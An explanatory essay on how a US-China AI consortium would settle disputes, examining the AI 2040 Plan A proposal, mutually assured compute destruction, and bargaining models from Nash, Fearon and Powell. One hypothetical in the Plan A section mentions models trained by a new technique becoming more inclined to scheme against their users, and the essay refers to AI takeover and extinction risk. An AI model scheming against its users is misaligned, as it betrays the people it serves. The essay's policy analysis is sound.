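# How an international AI consortium would settle disagreements between rival powers

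## What a consortium would have to decide, and what a determinate procedure is

An international AI consortium is a body through which several states jointly regulate or build advanced artificial intelligence. No such body yet includes both the United States and China, but researchers have drafted proposals for several, and most focus on those two countries because they have most of the computing power needed to train the strongest models. The United States has about 75% of the capacity in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, and China has about 15%. These figures come from the first report of the United Nations' scientific panel on AI, which *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) summarises.

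Before signing anything, a negotiator for either country would want to settle what happens if one power thinks a new way of training AI systems is safe and the other thinks it is dangerous. They might go on talking, vote, hand the matter to outside experts, or each do as it likes. These options lead to very different outcomes, and a treaty that doesn't choose among them leaves out the part that matters most in a serious disagreement.

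The proposals fall into three types. Under joint regulation, companies and governments keep building AI in their own countries while the consortium sets common limits and checks that everyone follows them, as in AI 2040: Plan A. Under a joint halt, the members ban work beyond a certain level of capability and use the consortium mainly to police the ban, as in the draft agreement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group in California. Under joint development, the members pool their money and talent in a single project and share what it produces, as in the "Intelsat for AGI" proposal. Intelsat was the satellite consortium of the 1960s, and AGI is artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most of what people can do.

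### The decisions, and what delay costs

All three families would have to make much the same decisions, though a joint development project would also have to decide what to build, who pays and who may use the result. Seven decisions matter most here.

1. Allowing or banning a training method. A developer might want to let one model train the next with very little human checking. If the method stays legal while the members argue, developers go on using it, and a later ban does nothing about copies of the resulting models that are already in other hands. If the method stays illegal, its supporters give up whatever it would have brought them, perhaps on account of a danger that does not exist.

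2. Raising a capability ceiling, which is a limit on how capable a model the members may train. Delay postpones the medicines, software and income that better models would bring. Chip factories also keep running in the meantime. Idle computing capacity piles up, so the jump on the day the ceiling rises is bigger, and so is the temptation to cheat before that day comes.

3. Pausing. The UN panel, as Tanner and colleagues report, found that the capacity of AI agents to carry out software tasks doubles roughly every four to seven months, while reliable methods of control lag behind. At that rate three months of argument end with systems 1.3 to 1.7 times as capable on this measure, and a year of argument with systems three to eight times as capable. The panel also warned that by the time the evidence of a danger is clear, it may be too late to act on it. So the members would have to decide on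 a pause while the evidence is still thin, which is when they are likeliest to disagree.

4. Resuming after a pause. The benefits of further progress wait, and honest members lose ground to any member that keeps working in secret. Some of the cost also falls much earlier: a state that expects the others to block a restart has good reason to refuse the pause in the first place.

5. Ordering an inspection. Days count here, and perhaps hours. The operators of a suspect data centre can delete records, move chips or stop a training run. If inspectors arrive late and find nothing, the suspect can point to their report as proof of innocence, and the other members may be worse off than if nobody had gone.

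6. Finding a violation. While the members argue, the accused state keeps the model it trained, and the others do not know whether their own obligations still hold. Some of them will decide for themselves and retaliate.

7. Changing the rules. The damage from delay is slow and easy to miss. Suppose a treaty forbids training runs above a fixed amount of computation. Researchers keep finding ways to get the same capability out of less computation, so the limit grows looser every year, although nobody has voted to loosen it.

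Delay usually favors some members over others. A state with something to hide gains from a long argument about an inspection, and a state in the lead gains from a long argument about a pause. Either may deliberately prolong the discussion.

### Determinate, predictable, wise and binding

A decision procedure is the rule that turns the members' positions into a decision by the consortium. Let *X* be the set of possible outcomes, for instance "permit" and "ban". Each member submits a position, *p*, which may be blank if the member abstains or is absent. The rule may also depend on some other input, *s*, such as the result of a safety test, a chairman's ruling or a coin toss. With two members, A and B, the procedure is a function *f*(*p*A, *p*B, *s*) whose value is an outcome in *X*.

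The procedure is determinate if *f* has exactly one value for every combination of inputs, including those in which the members disagree or all do nothing. That value can be "no change", provided the rule specifies it.

A rule can fail this standard by leaving a gap. "The members shall decide by consensus" produces no outcome when there is no consensus, unless the treaty includes a fallback. A rule can also produce two outcomes at once. If one article of a treaty lets a safety committee suspend a training run, another lets the governing council authorise the same run, and no article ranks the two bodies, each side can cite the treaty when they disagree.

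A procedure is predictable to the extent that someone who knows the members' positions can tell the outcome in advance. Suppose two states agree to settle a dispute over a training method by tossing a coin, with heads permitting the method and tails banning it. This procedure is determinate because the toss leaves no doubt about the decision, but it is as unpredictable as a choice between two outcomes can be. In the notation above, *f* is complete, but nobody knows *s* until the coin lands.

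The opposite combination is common in ordinary life. A club may have no voting rule, but everyone knows that the other members always give way to the one who owns the building. An outsider could predict its decisions correctly for years. If a second member bought half the building, those predictions would stop working, and the club would have no rule for settling disagreements.

A wise procedure is one that produces good outcomes, which for an AI consortium means roughly that it lets safe work go ahead and stops dangerous work. A determinate procedure can be unwise. For example, a treaty could require the consortium to permit every method on which the members disagree. This rule would be entirely predictable, but sooner or later it would probably allow something terrible. Two able governments talking in good faith, however, might reach a wise decision without any procedure.

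A procedure is binding if the members who opposed a decision carry it out anyway. This can mean that they have a legal duty to comply or that they comply in practice. The two don't always coincide, because states sometimes ignore legal duties and sometimes honour informal promises for years. The United Nations General Assembly has a determinate procedure, since it counts votes by a clear rule, but most of its resolutions are recommendations that a state may disregard. A treaty in which two states promise to carry out whatever they jointly agree may bind them tightly, but it is not determinate, because it produces no decision when they fail to agree.

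Arguments about consortium proposals go wrong when people confuse one of these properties with another. A critic who shows that majority voting would lead to reckless decisions has shown that it is unwise, but the vote still yields a decision. A defender may reply that sensible governments would surely find a compromise. That prediction may well be right, but the proposal would still lack a rule for reaching a decision.

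### Two states and a scale

To compare procedures on the same dispute, suppose two members, State A and State B, must choose how strict their common limits on AI will be, on a scale from 0 (no limits) to 10 (a full halt). State A wants 3 and State B wants 7. Each prefers outcomes closer to its own point, so A ranks an outcome *x* by the distance |*x* − 3| and B ranks it by |*x* − 7|. A therefore prefers 4 to 5 and 5 to 6, while B ranks these levels in reverse. A is indifferent between 1 and 5, since each is two steps from 3.

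A and B both prefer 3 to 1, because 3 is exactly what A wants and is two steps nearer to what B wants. They also both prefer 7 to 9, because 7 is exactly what B wants and is two steps nearer to what A wants. At any level below 3 or above 7, some change would please both states. They conflict only in the range from 3 to 7, where each step towards one state's preferred level is a step away from the other's.

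These preferences don't determine a level within that range. A and B have not agreed to settle on the midpoint, 5, even though it may look fair, and each could argue that its own figure is the natural place to start. The preferences also don't show who is right. B's 7 may be ordinary prudence or a great waste, depending on facts about AI that neither state knows for certain.

### What exists in late 2026

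At a summit in Washington in September 2026, Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed on a dialogue about AI, which the Trump administration prefers to call "super intelligence", and on a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The White House and China's State Council used nearly identical wording to describe the dialogue's purpose, which is to "exchange views on risks and benefits", according to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). That wording doesn't give the dialogue any power to make decisions. Trump also said at the time that he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

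The incident channel is narrower still. Berkowitz (2026) noted in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear which incidents would be serious enough for the channel, or what each side would tell the other. By mid-November, neither government had said publicly who would staff it or what would follow an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Even if the channel works perfectly, it only carries warnings, so if Washington receives one and asks Beijing to shut a system down, Beijing can refuse.

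The two leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had said beforehand that he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. Afterwards he instead announced an understanding that no major military operation should start without human involvement. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) mentions no formal session of the AI dialogue, and reports that the US Commerce Department moved to tighten China's access to advanced chips in the same week. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, pointed out that neither side had explained how the understanding would work. The two governments share a principle but have no agreed procedure for settling disputes over whether an operation was "major" or how much a human must do to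 count as involved.

China has meanwhile founded an organisation that outwardly resembles a consortium, the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), based in Shanghai. Twenty-nine countries, including Russia and Brazil, signed its founding agreement in July 2026, as Stan (2026) reported in *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai*. By November it had 38 founding members, and China had become the first to ratify the agreement. A Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesman, quoted by Cao and Sun (2026) for the state news agency Xinhua, was still referring then to the work of setting it up. The United States is not a member.

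It is harder to say how much WAICO could decide. A month before the signing, Guey, Bougault and colleagues (2026) scored fifteen AI governance institutions and instruments in a draft paper, *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)*, giving one point each for a charter, a secretariat, a budget, voting rules and a defined membership. WAICO scored one out of five, and it was still undecided who would pay and who would make decisions. The treaty has since filled some of these gaps by creating a Council, which takes the decisions, and a Secretariat, according to Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law at the University of the Aegean. Magliveras thinks WAICO might one day produce legally binding principles without needing a new treaty for each. These would bind only its members, and the country with three quarters of the computing power would not be one.

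Both powers take part in the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which brought all 193 member states together for the first time in July 2026. The Dialogue is a forum for discussion, and the co-chairs of the scientific panel that informs it declined even to recommend policies, saying this would politicise their evidence.

So none of these arrangements can make a decision that binds both the United States and China. If the two disagreed over a training method now, the dispute would probably go to Trump and Xi, who would have no rule to apply. They are next due to meet at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

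## The dispute over AI 2040's missing decision procedure

AI 2040: Plan A is probably the most detailed public plan for a consortium of the United States and China. The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group directed by former OpenAI employee Daniel Kokotajlo, released it on 9 July 2026. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), it is a year-by-year story in which the two governments slow AI down to delay superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, until the world is ready for it. In the story, superintelligence arrives in 2040; it would have arrived in 2030 if the two governments had not intervened. In its launch statement, *AI 2040* (2026), the group calls the plan "a recommendation, not a prediction", though one it finds "plausible enough to aim for".

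*AI 2040* explains at length how each country would check on the other, but says much less about how the two would settle disagreements. That was the main objection in *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* (2026), a post on LessWrong, a forum where many AI safety researchers write. One of the plan's authors replied in the comments, and the critic answered.

### How Plan A works

Scott Alexander, a blogger who wrote some of the text, explains the deal's first steps in *Introducing Plan A* (2026). The United States and China take joint control of the supply of new AI chips, track down the existing ones, and move nearly all of them into licensed data centres that the other side's auditors can inspect. The AI Futures Project estimates that the search would find 98.5% of existing chips. All new training stops and resumes only after "a long period of negotiations", as the blogger hardlyworking1 puts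 it in *Executive summary* (2026).

From then on, companies keep building and selling AI, but they must publish their algorithms and training methods, though not the trained models. AI 2040 calls this total research transparency. A shared ceiling limits how capable the models may be, and both countries raise it at the same time and rate. In the mid-2030s they hold it at about the level of the most gifted humans and use those systems to work on making AI safe. Other countries join as what Alexander calls "sort-of-but-not-really-voting observers". They follow the rules in exchange for data centres, access to the models and a share of the wealth.

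Mutually assured compute destruction (MACD) is supposed to keep both powers in the deal. Each side can destroy the other's AI computing capacity, but would lose its own by doing so. Tom Davidson describes one version in Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* (2026). The United States puts almost all its data centres in Mongolia, and its chips run only while China keeps sending them encrypted "continue" messages. China makes itself similarly vulnerable. Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* (2026) that MACD is a version of Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, an earlier proposal in which rival powers deter each other by threatening to disable each other's AI projects.

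Davidson calls the chips that pile up under the deal "dry tinder". The world keeps making them, but the rules bar their use in the most dangerous research. If the deal collapsed, their owners could switch them all to that research at once. MACD is meant to prevent this by destroying the chips.

### A phone call in 2031

The critic quotes an episode in which the two powers disagree. In 2031 a Chinese company gets promising early results in continual learning, which would let a model keep learning while people use it. The company thinks that with more investment it could build an AI that learns on the job from fairly little data. Because all research is public, companies and nonprofits around the world soon notice, and an argument begins.

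Continual learning would be worth a great deal of money. But developers in the story show that a model is safe by studying it before release, and learning new abilities afterwards would invalidate those studies. The discovery would also help any secret AI project. Chinese regulators think the method is fine, while American regulators and independent risk assessors want a ban. The dispute reaches the US president, who calls Xi Jinping. The two leaders "bargain and threaten" and yell at each other. Xi agrees to a ban if the United States adopts one too, and the two leaders leave the details to the regulators.

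The authors generalize from this that the "equilibrium" is for a training practice to be banned everywhere once "a majority of nations (weighted by bargaining clout)" agrees that it is unsafe.

That sounds like weighted voting, but a weighted vote needs a list of weights, and there is none for clout. In the notation *f*(*p*A, *p*B, *s*), the extra input *s* would be the relative clout of the two sides, and they would probably disagree about that as much as about the training method. They would find out who had more clout by seeing who gave way. So the rule describes how disputes would tend to end, as the word "equilibrium" suggests, and it is not determinate. It's also unclear who the voters are. "A majority of nations" suggests many voters, but if the other countries barely vote, the weighted majority is whichever of the two powers is stronger.

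The episode is also a fairly easy case, since everyone notices the problem quickly and the leaders give it their attention. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of the AI Futures Project's announcement imagined a messier one. An Indian company publishes a vague paper about a new training dataset, with the approval of a lenient regulator. Academics start to feel that the Indian model has become smarter, although standard tests don't show it. The American agency responsible has 200 staff and many other complaints to handle, and by the time its talks with India make progress, European and American companies have copied the technique. A month later, signs emerge that models trained this way may be more inclined to scheme against their users. The agency takes another month to reach the president, who is busy with a war in the Middle East.

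In this version, nobody blocks a decision, but the matter never becomes urgent enough for anyone to force one, and the technique spreads in the meantime. The commenter doubted that such a system could slow progress by more than a factor of two, and preferred controls on chips and the factories that make them. Another commenter thought AI 2040 gave personal diplomacy too large a role, because international cooperation usually relies on procedure.

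### Why a government might refuse to sign

The critic doubts that governments would accept the deal. MACD would put a large and growing part of each country's economy at the mercy of its greatest rival, so a government would first want to know what happens between a disagreement and the destruction of one country's computers by the other. The critic asks whether the plan is to have "a regularly scheduled Cuban Missile Crisis", and expects both governments to hold back if their leaders would just yell at each other during that time.

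A rough calculation shows when this would matter. Suppose a government thinks a working deal is 10 units better than no deal, and losing its computing capacity is 90 units worse. If *p* is the chance that some dispute ends in destruction of that capacity, signing is worth 10(1 − *p*) − 90*p*, which is positive only when *p* is below 10%. With one serious dispute a year for ten years, the government signs if each dispute has a 1% chance of ending in destruction, because the total risk is about 9.6%, but refuses if each has a 2% chance, because the total is about 18%.

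These numbers are invented, but no official could tell a 1% risk from a 2% risk by imagining a phone call between two future leaders. A fixed procedure might lower the risk, or at least make it easier to estimate. Still, a government frightened enough of an uncontrolled race would sign without one. If it thought a working deal was 90 units better than no deal, it would accept any risk below 50%.

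The 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union is a partial precedent for signing an agreement without a decision procedure. It limited both countries' missile defences, which kept each open to nuclear attack, and set up a joint commission that could discuss disputes but not impose an answer. But both countries were already vulnerable when they signed, whereas MACD would create a new vulnerability. The critic similarly contrasts the "diffuse and uncertain" danger of an AI takeover with the "concrete and definite" danger that MACD would pose.

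In the comments, the critic added that a government might trigger MACD for reasons unrelated to AI safety. If China's economy depended less on AI chips than America's, Beijing might gain by destroying everyone's chips. Beijing might also fear that an unstable American president would trigger MACD on a whim. Both worries seem reasonable, but they are objections to MACD itself. A decision procedure would do little about either, because neither government would be trying to settle a dispute about training methods.

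The critic's comparison with nuclear deterrence is more about procedure. Radar stations in Siberia, Greenland and Canada can detect a missile launch, and each side knows that the other can see it. No such signal exists for dangerous AI. The critic asks readers to imagine that the only sign of a nuclear launch was agreement among a panel of experts "notorious for disagreeing among themselves". Deterrence would be much weaker, because neither side could be sure what would provoke the other.

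How far this applies depends on the dispute. If China hid a data centre, inspectors might find the chips, and both sides would know which rule China had broken. In the 2031 episode, the Chinese company works in the open, and the two governments disagree about whether its work is dangerous, which inspections won't settle. Until they decide whether continual learning is allowed, they can't say whether carrying on with it breaks the deal, so it is unclear what MACD is supposed to deter.

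### What the deal would settle

The critic also argues that agreements exist to narrow the space for bargaining. The critic cites the World Trade Organization, whose dispute system is meant to allow settlements that differ from what the balance of power alone would dictate. If the two leaders still bargain and threaten after signing, the critic argues, the deal has failed to serve the main purpose of an international agreement.

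Plan A narrows the bargaining somewhat. In the earlier example, State A and State B use a scale from 0 to 10. Without a deal, each state chooses its own limit, so there are 121 possible combinations in whole numbers. A shared ceiling requires both to have the same limit, which leaves 11. This prevents one state from racing ahead while the other holds back, which matters a lot to both. But A still wants 3 and B wants 7, and the deal has no rule for choosing between them.

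Nuclear arms treaties could leave more to goodwill than Plan A can. Alexander points out that START and New START, which limited American and Russian nuclear weapons, held for a few decades before tensions over Ukraine led to New START's suspension in 2023. Their negotiators wrote the main limits into the text, so the parties didn't have to agree on new ones every year. Under Plan A, the ceiling keeps moving, and new training methods would need rulings as they appear. One commenter on the critic's post accepted that the deal "requires systematic renegotiations".

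The plan also depends heavily on those rulings. Publishing every discovery is supposed to discourage companies from looking for better algorithms, since their rivals could copy them immediately. But according to a podcast host who commented under the AI Futures Project's announcement, one of the authors conceded that "the load-bearing part" of the slowdown in algorithms has to come from regulators. If so, the Consortium has to keep deciding what companies may do, as well as monitoring them, and its two strongest members have to keep agreeing on those decisions.

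### Hopes and predictions

The Consortium in AI 2040 makes decisions that the scenario considers good. It keeps publicly released models bad at AI research, extends monitoring to robots, and pauses when the models reach the level of top human experts. The critic argues that if only a balance of power produces these decisions, AI 2040 should treat them as uncertain. The critic also can't tell whether AI 2040 is predicting good decisions or hoping for them.

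By Alexander's account, AI 2040 assumes that America makes only good choices, while everyone else behaves naturally, which includes trying to thwart America when they have reason to. A joint decision in the scenario therefore rests partly on an assumption and partly on a prediction. For the 2031 decision, AI 2040 assumes America's good judgment about continual learning and predicts Xi's concession.

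Suppose an American company had made the discovery and Beijing wanted the ban. If the danger was real, the America in AI 2040 would presumably agree to the ban, since it always chooses well. A real president might refuse to agree with so much money at stake.

Calling Plan A a recommendation is only a partial defence. *AI 2040* can recommend that Washington seek a pause, but any claim that Beijing would agree is a prediction and needs an argument. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* (2026), reports that individual authors give Plan A a 3 to 15% chance of happening. They also estimate a roughly 48% chance that the agreement would collapse or become seriously impaired within ten years. Friedman thinks they confuse a shared interest in avoiding disaster with a bargain that both sides would have reason to keep.

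Even without a written rule, the Consortium would pause if both powers wanted to, and a rule wouldn't stop them from voting to carry on. A rule would help when the powers disagree, because it would give AI 2040's prediction a better basis.

The same confusion between hopes and predictions came up over the consortium's other members. One of the authors wrote in the comments that a consortium of several governments, some of them real democracies, would be much less dangerous than a single global dictator. The critic doubted that democracies other than the United States would get any real say, because China would object to a consortium that could outvote it. The critic couldn't tell whether the authors thought transparency and MACD would lead to a consortium in which many democracies had influence, or saw that as a bonus the world was unlikely to get.

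### Whether any rule would suit both powers

The critic suspects that AI 2040 could hardly have avoided leaving the gap. Any procedure acceptable to Washington would tend to be unacceptable to Beijing, and vice versa. If only the two of them vote, every disagreement ends in a tie. If other countries also vote, one of them may hold the tiebreaking vote, and the critic doubts that either power would willingly let another country decide.

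The authors did leave the gap on purpose, but for a different reason. The author who replied said they had debated how much structure to impose and still thought they had made the best choice. Under that choice, countries would "muddle through" case by case.

*Article IV* of the draft treaty on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* includes a decision rule. Countries may freely carry out training runs of less than 10²² computing operations, while larger runs face oversight or a ban. An Executive Council can authorise exceptions by a two-thirds vote, for instance for medical technology or self-driving vehicles. If too few members vote for an exception, the limits stay in place, so a disagreement over exceptions has a defined outcome. But neither the United States nor China has signed the draft, so it is evidence that a rule can be written, not that the two powers would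 accept one.

The critic's argument is also strongest when each power can tell in advance whom a rule will favour. Beijing would see at once that giving an American ally the deciding vote favours Washington. It would be harder to tell whom a ban on any training method that either power considers dangerous would favour. This rule treats the two alike, and in 2031 it would have produced the same ban without any threats. It does favour whichever power is more cautious, so a government that expected to be in the lead might refuse it. But today's leader may not lead in 2031, so I wouldn't rule out agreement.

 

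If, as the critic says, governments won't sign without a procedure, and if no procedure would suit them both, better drafting couldn't save Plan A or any other deal that relied on MACD. But the critic claims only that acceptable rules would "tend to be" hard to find, so negotiators might still find some.

### Better than no deal?

The author who replied invited anyone with a better idea for a specific governance structure to propose it, and said the group would gladly adopt it if it worked. The author added that even the "relatively structureless" version was a significant improvement on the status quo.

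The second point is fair. The critic has given good reasons to think that Plan A would be better with a good decision procedure, but even without one it could be much better than no deal. With no deal, the two countries might have the same quarrel over continual learning, and their leaders could still yell at each other on the phone, but each side would probably know less about the other's research and have less reason to expect both to keep to a ban. The critic mostly replied that a deal can't improve on the status quo if governments refuse to sign it.

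Davidson's dry tinder gives another reason for doubt, because it means that a failed deal could be worse than none. Forethought compares two views of the risk. On the first, a runaway acceleration of AI is coming anyway and is 99% likely to cause human extinction, so a faster one can't make things much worse. On the second, a shortage of computing power would prevent such an acceleration if there were no deal, and the risk of extinction would be 10%. In that case, a deal that let chips pile up and later collapsed could set off the acceleration.

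AI 2040 offers MACD as the remedy, but a government would have to be willing to sacrifice its own AI industry along with its rival's, possibly over a disagreement about whether a training method was dangerous. If it backed down, the chips would survive and the race could restart with more of them. Going ahead would badly damage both economies. Whether Plan A is better than the status quo therefore depends partly on how often disputes reach that point, and a decision procedure is supposed to make that less frequent.

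The day after the release, AI Futures Project published a list of open problems, *Plan A: Suggestions For Further Work* (2026). The list includes the design of an American regulator, the attitude of the Chinese Communist Party and the chance that the deal breaks down, but not how the Consortium would make decisions. It comes closest in a passage on the theft of AI models. In the story, training resumes in January 2030 because the members are confident that they can prevent such theft. If they weren't confident, they could stay paused, although the list describes it as "somewhat loadbearing" that they can eventually reach a consensus. If a restart required consensus, any member could hold it up by remaining unconvinced.

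The same list includes the objection that other plans stay abstract, since a plan that nobody has worked through in detail is more likely to have hidden difficulties or contradictions. The critic makes much the same complaint about the Consortium, arguing that its members would have some bad incentives under any rules, and that AI 2040 makes those incentives harder to find in advance by leaving the rules out.

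## Bargaining by relative power, and why its results are hard to predict

When no rule settles a dispute, each state compares the offer with its disagreement payoff, which is what it would get if the talks failed. The better a state would do without a deal, the better the terms it can hold out for. In the 2031 quarrel over continual learning, the result would therefore depend on how each country would fare if its leader ended the call without a deal.

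Economists and political scientists have turned this idea into models that produce numbers, but a forecaster would need to know a great deal to get a definite prediction from them.

### Splitting a known gain

In *The Bargaining Problem*, Nash (1950) asked what two people should each expect from a chance to cooperate. He assumed that both are highly rational, bargain equally well and know each other's preferences completely. A settlement has to meet several conditions. There must be no alternative that both would prefer. If the situation looks the same from both sides, the two must do equally well. And if they would choose some outcome from a long list, removing other outcomes must not change their choice. The only settlement that meets the conditions is the one that maximises the product of the two sides' gains over their disagreement payoffs.

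The result is simple when the gain is something like money that the two can divide freely. Call the gain *G*, and the disagreement payoffs *d*A and *d*B. A's share *x* maximises (*x* − *d*A)(*G* − *x* − *d*B), which gives

*x* = *d*A + (*G* − *d*A − *d*B)/2.

Each side gets its disagreement payoff, which is what it would get without a deal, plus half of the remaining surplus. Suppose the total gain is 100 and each side's disagreement payoff is 20. That leaves 60 to share, so each side gets 50. If A's disagreement payoff is 40 and B's is still 20, only 40 is left to share, so A gets 60 and B gets 40.

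Now suppose each side believes it has 40 and the other has 20. Both demand 60, which adds up to 120, so there is no deal while both insist. A 50/50 split would still be better for both than no deal, since each would get 50 instead of 40. But each thinks the other is exaggerating its strength and waits for it to give way.

The same method gives an answer to the dispute on the scale from 0 to 10, where State A wants a limit of 3 and State B wants 7. Suppose failure would be as bad for A as a limit five steps from its ideal, and as bad for B as a limit six steps from its own. At a limit *x* between 3 and 7, A's gain over failure is 8 − *x* and B's is *x* − 1. The product of these gains is largest at 4.5, which is on A's side of the midpoint because failure would be worse for B. If the two losses from failure were swapped, the answer would be 5.5. A forecaster would therefore have to know which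 government feared failure more, which is difficult because governments work hard to hide it.

Nash also left threats out of the 1950 model by assuming that neither side can affect the other without its consent, but rival powers clearly can. In the case where both have 20, suppose A can threaten something that would lower its own payoff by 5 and B's by 15 if the talks failed. The disagreement payoffs become 15 and 5, and the formula now gives A 55. A threat that would hurt both sides, as MACD would, helps the side it would hurt less.

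Under Plan A, the disagreement payoffs would also depend on how the deal ended. Davidson's essay for Forethought notes that in the scenario, the United States has 35% of the world's computing capacity in 2040 and China has 20%. But the United States holds 80% of the chips in cold storage, which MACD cannot reach, and China holds 8%. After a collapse, China would have a little over half as much computing capacity as the United States if nobody used MACD, but a tenth as much if both sides did. Davidson doubts that China would use it even after catching the Americans cheating, because China would lose its own data centres and probably harm its chances in the race that followed. China's bargaining strength in an ordinary dispute would therefore depend partly on a guess about whether it would use MACD if the deal collapsed.

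### The range of acceptable bargains

Nash's formula picks one settlement, whereas *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon, 1995) shows only which settlements both sides would prefer to a fight. In its model, two states dispute something that they can divide on a scale from 0 to 1, where A wants 1 and B wants 0. If they fight, the winner takes everything, and A wins with probability *p*. Fighting also causes losses of *a* to A and *b* to B.

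A can expect *p* − *a* from a fight, so it will accept any settlement better than that. B can expect 1 − *p* − *b*, so it will accept any settlement that leaves A with less than *p* + *b*. Both will therefore accept any settlement that gives A between *p* − *a* and *p* + *b*, a range as wide as their combined losses from fighting, *a* + *b*.

In Fearon's example, two sides are dividing $100. Either can start a fight, which costs each side $20 and gives each an even chance of winning the whole sum. A fight is therefore worth $30 on average to each side, so both do better with any split that gives each of them more than $30. In whole dollars, there are 39 such splits, from $31/$69 to $69/$31. The model shows that neither side will end up with $10 or $90, but not which of the 39 splits they will agree on.

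If a fight cost each side only $5, nine acceptable bargains would be left. If it cost each side $50, fighting would be worth nothing to either, and both would accept any split that gave each at least a dollar. The more a conflict would hurt, the less the outcome depends on who would win it. If a consortium relies on a ruinous threat to keep the peace, the threat makes it more likely that some acceptable bargain exists, but it also makes the balance of power a poorer guide to which bargain the members will reach.

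The range of bargains both sides would accept narrows when they have less to lose from a conflict, and it can disappear if they disagree about who would prevail. Suppose A puts its own chance of prevailing at *p*₁ and B puts A's chance at *p*₂, and fighting would lose them *a* and *b* respectively. A insists on at least *p*₁ − *a*, and B will concede at most *p*₂ + *b*. No bargain satisfies both if *p*₁ − *p*₂ is greater than *a* + *b*, that is, if A's estimate exceeds B's by more than their combined losses from fighting. For example, if each would lose 0.1, and A puts its chance at 0.7 while B puts it at 0.4, A demands at least 0.6 and B offers no more than 0.5.

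In an AI rivalry, "prevailing" could mean winning a race after the deal broke down, and estimates of who would win could differ a lot. The critique *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* puts the American lead in AI models at perhaps eight months, but leaves open whether the lead will grow or shrink, whether it would bring the United States general dominance, and whether China would notice in time if it did. Officials in Washington and Beijing could reasonably give opposite answers to all three questions, each favoring their own side.

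Fearon points out that the two governments often have good reasons not to fix this by sharing what they know. In 1904 Russia's leaders were almost certain that they could beat Japan. The Japanese chief of staff put Japan's chances at fifty-fifty if it attacked at once, partly because Japanese intelligence had given the army a good picture of Russian weaknesses. Japan had offered compromises over Korea and Manchuria throughout 1903, and a better-informed Russia might have accepted one. But Russia had no reason to believe boasts about the Japanese army, and if Japan had explained how it planned to win, the plan might have stopped working. A government whose best AI system can break into its rival's networks has the same difficulty, because a demonstration would show the rival what to repair.

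A state may also know the odds of winning but not how much the other side fears a fight. In the $100 example, suppose that A would get $30 from fighting. A thinks there is a 70% chance that B will concede as much as $80, and a 30% chance that B will fight rather than concede more than $60. If A asks for $60, it gets $60. If it asks for $80, it has a 70% chance of getting $80 and a 30% chance of getting $30, an average of $65. So a rational A asks for $80 and accepts a 30% risk of conflict. B can declare that it will never concede more than $60, but A can't learn B's limit from this, because B would say the same if it were willing to concede $80.

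Words like these had little effect in July 1914. The German foreign secretary had already predicted "some blustering in St. Petersburg" when Russia warned that it would not tolerate an attack on Serbia. States therefore look for signals that a bluffer wouldn't want to send, such as mobilising troops, but these can cause the conflict they were meant to avoid. In a dispute about AI, a government might cut off chip exports or suspend inspections to show that it was serious.

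### When the balance is moving

Plan A's research transparency would remove some of this ignorance. But two states can fully agree about their relative power and still fail to reach a bargain if they expect that power to change. *War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell 2006) argues that a rising state can promise to be generous later, but will have a strong reason to demand more once it is stronger. Knowing this, the declining state may prefer to fight while its chances are still good. In Fearon's account of the same problem, the declining state fears "the peace it will have to accept" after its rival has grown stronger, even if it doesn't fear an attack.

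Powell's model shows how big the shift has to be. Suppose fighting destroys a share *k* of whatever is in dispute, and the rising state's chance of winning will jump by Δ in the next period and then stay there. If both states care about the future nearly as much as the present, the declining one will fight now whenever

Δ(1 − *k*) > *k*.

Suppose two states have even odds of winning a war, and fighting would destroy a fifth of the value in dispute. By fighting now, the declining state can expect half of the remaining 0.8, or 0.40. If its rival's chance of winning is about to rise to 80%, the rival will soon be able to get 0.64 by force, which leaves at most 0.36 for the declining state, so it does better by fighting now. If the rival's chance will rise only to 70%, the declining state could get up to 0.44 by waiting, and peace is possible. A slow shift also gives the declining state more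 reason to wait, because it gets many years of good terms before the bad ones arrive.

A lead in AI might grow faster than almost anything else in international politics. The Forethought essay reports the AI Futures Project's estimate that each tenfold increase in computing capacity would make a runaway acceleration of AI about five times faster. Plan A's stock of chips grows roughly a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. An acceleration that would once have taken a year would take a couple of weeks in 2033 and less than a day in 2040. If either estimate is roughly right, the country that moved first could go from parity to dominance before the other had begun to organize a response.

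Some writers therefore expect a country that is falling behind to attack. *The Case for a Joint U.S.-China AI Lab* (Goldstein and Salib, 2025) argues that a preventive strike may be that country's last hope of avoiding permanent military inferiority. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) cites a war game about the race to superintelligence in which the runners-up regularly resorted to direct military conflict. War games are weak evidence of what governments would do, since the players don't face the consequences. *The Manhattan Trap* also argues that a government trying to keep its project secure would probably concentrate it, which would make it easier to destroy in a single attack.

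*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) gives reasons to doubt that states would go this far. Policymakers with no experience of superintelligence may dismiss it as science fiction, and an attack might not eliminate the rival's AI programme. A government also seems unlikely to start a war with a nuclear-armed rival over research that looks harmless. But the United States did risk nuclear war over missiles in Cuba, and visible signs of runaway acceleration in AI might frighten a government as much. The danger depends on what the weaker side believes at the time, which is hard to predict.

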